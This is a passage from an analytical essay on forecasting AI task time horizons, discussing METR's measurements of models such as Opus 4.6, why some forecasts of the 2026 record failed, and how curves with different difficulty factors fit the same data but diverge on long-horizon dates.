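With a doubling time of six to eight months, Opus 4.6's 70 minutes would grow to three to four hours by December, so the superforecasters seem to have assumed the old growth rate. Their forecast failed because its starting level was out of date; it failed within weeks, too soon for the growth rate to have made much difference. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since February 24 and had announced it on April 7, and METR added it to its chart on May 8. Anyone forecasting the record for December needed to account for models that companies had already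 built but METR hadn't yet measured.

### Scoring forecasts above 16 hours

METR's measurement limit of 16 hours makes Cotra's forecast for 2026 hard to check. Her 20th percentile is just below the limit, and her median, 80th percentile and revised guess are all above it. A result of "over 16 hours" counts against the seven-month line but doesn't show whether the true figure is 24 hours or 100, which are more than two doublings apart. Over the 11 months from Cotra's forecast to December, an error of that size would make a doubling time of four months look like anything from about two months to well over a year.

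The November update moved the limit, but the problem remains because the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. If those estimates are twice the true lengths, the reported work-week horizon is really 20 hours, and Cotra's January median was slightly too high. Redwood Research's forecast of horizons of years to decades on easily checked software is even harder to score, because no suite measures that range.

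### What one correct forecast can show

A curve with any value of *r* will pass through a given measured horizon if its first doubling has the right length, so a measurement on one date can't determine the curve's shape. The table gives three curves that start at 50 minutes in February 2025 and reach exactly 12 hours with Opus 4.6.

| Difficulty factor *r* | First doubling | One-month horizon | Ten-year horizon |
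|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4 months | September 2026 | May 2027 |
| 1 | 3 months | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 months | June 2027 | July 2031 |

Any of these curves would have given a correct forecast for February 2026, but their dates for reaching a ten-year horizon differ by more than four years.

A later measurement should help, but only if the earlier one is accurate. All three curves give more than 60 hours for November 2026, well above the reported work week. That could mean growth is slowing or that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high. If the model's true horizon was 8 hours 20 minutes, one of Barry's alternatives, a curve with *r* = 1.1 reaches 37 hours in November. If it was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, a curve with *r* = 0.9 reaches 42 hours. Both curves match the work week about equally well, but the first reaches a ten-year horizon in October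 2032 and the second in March 2028.
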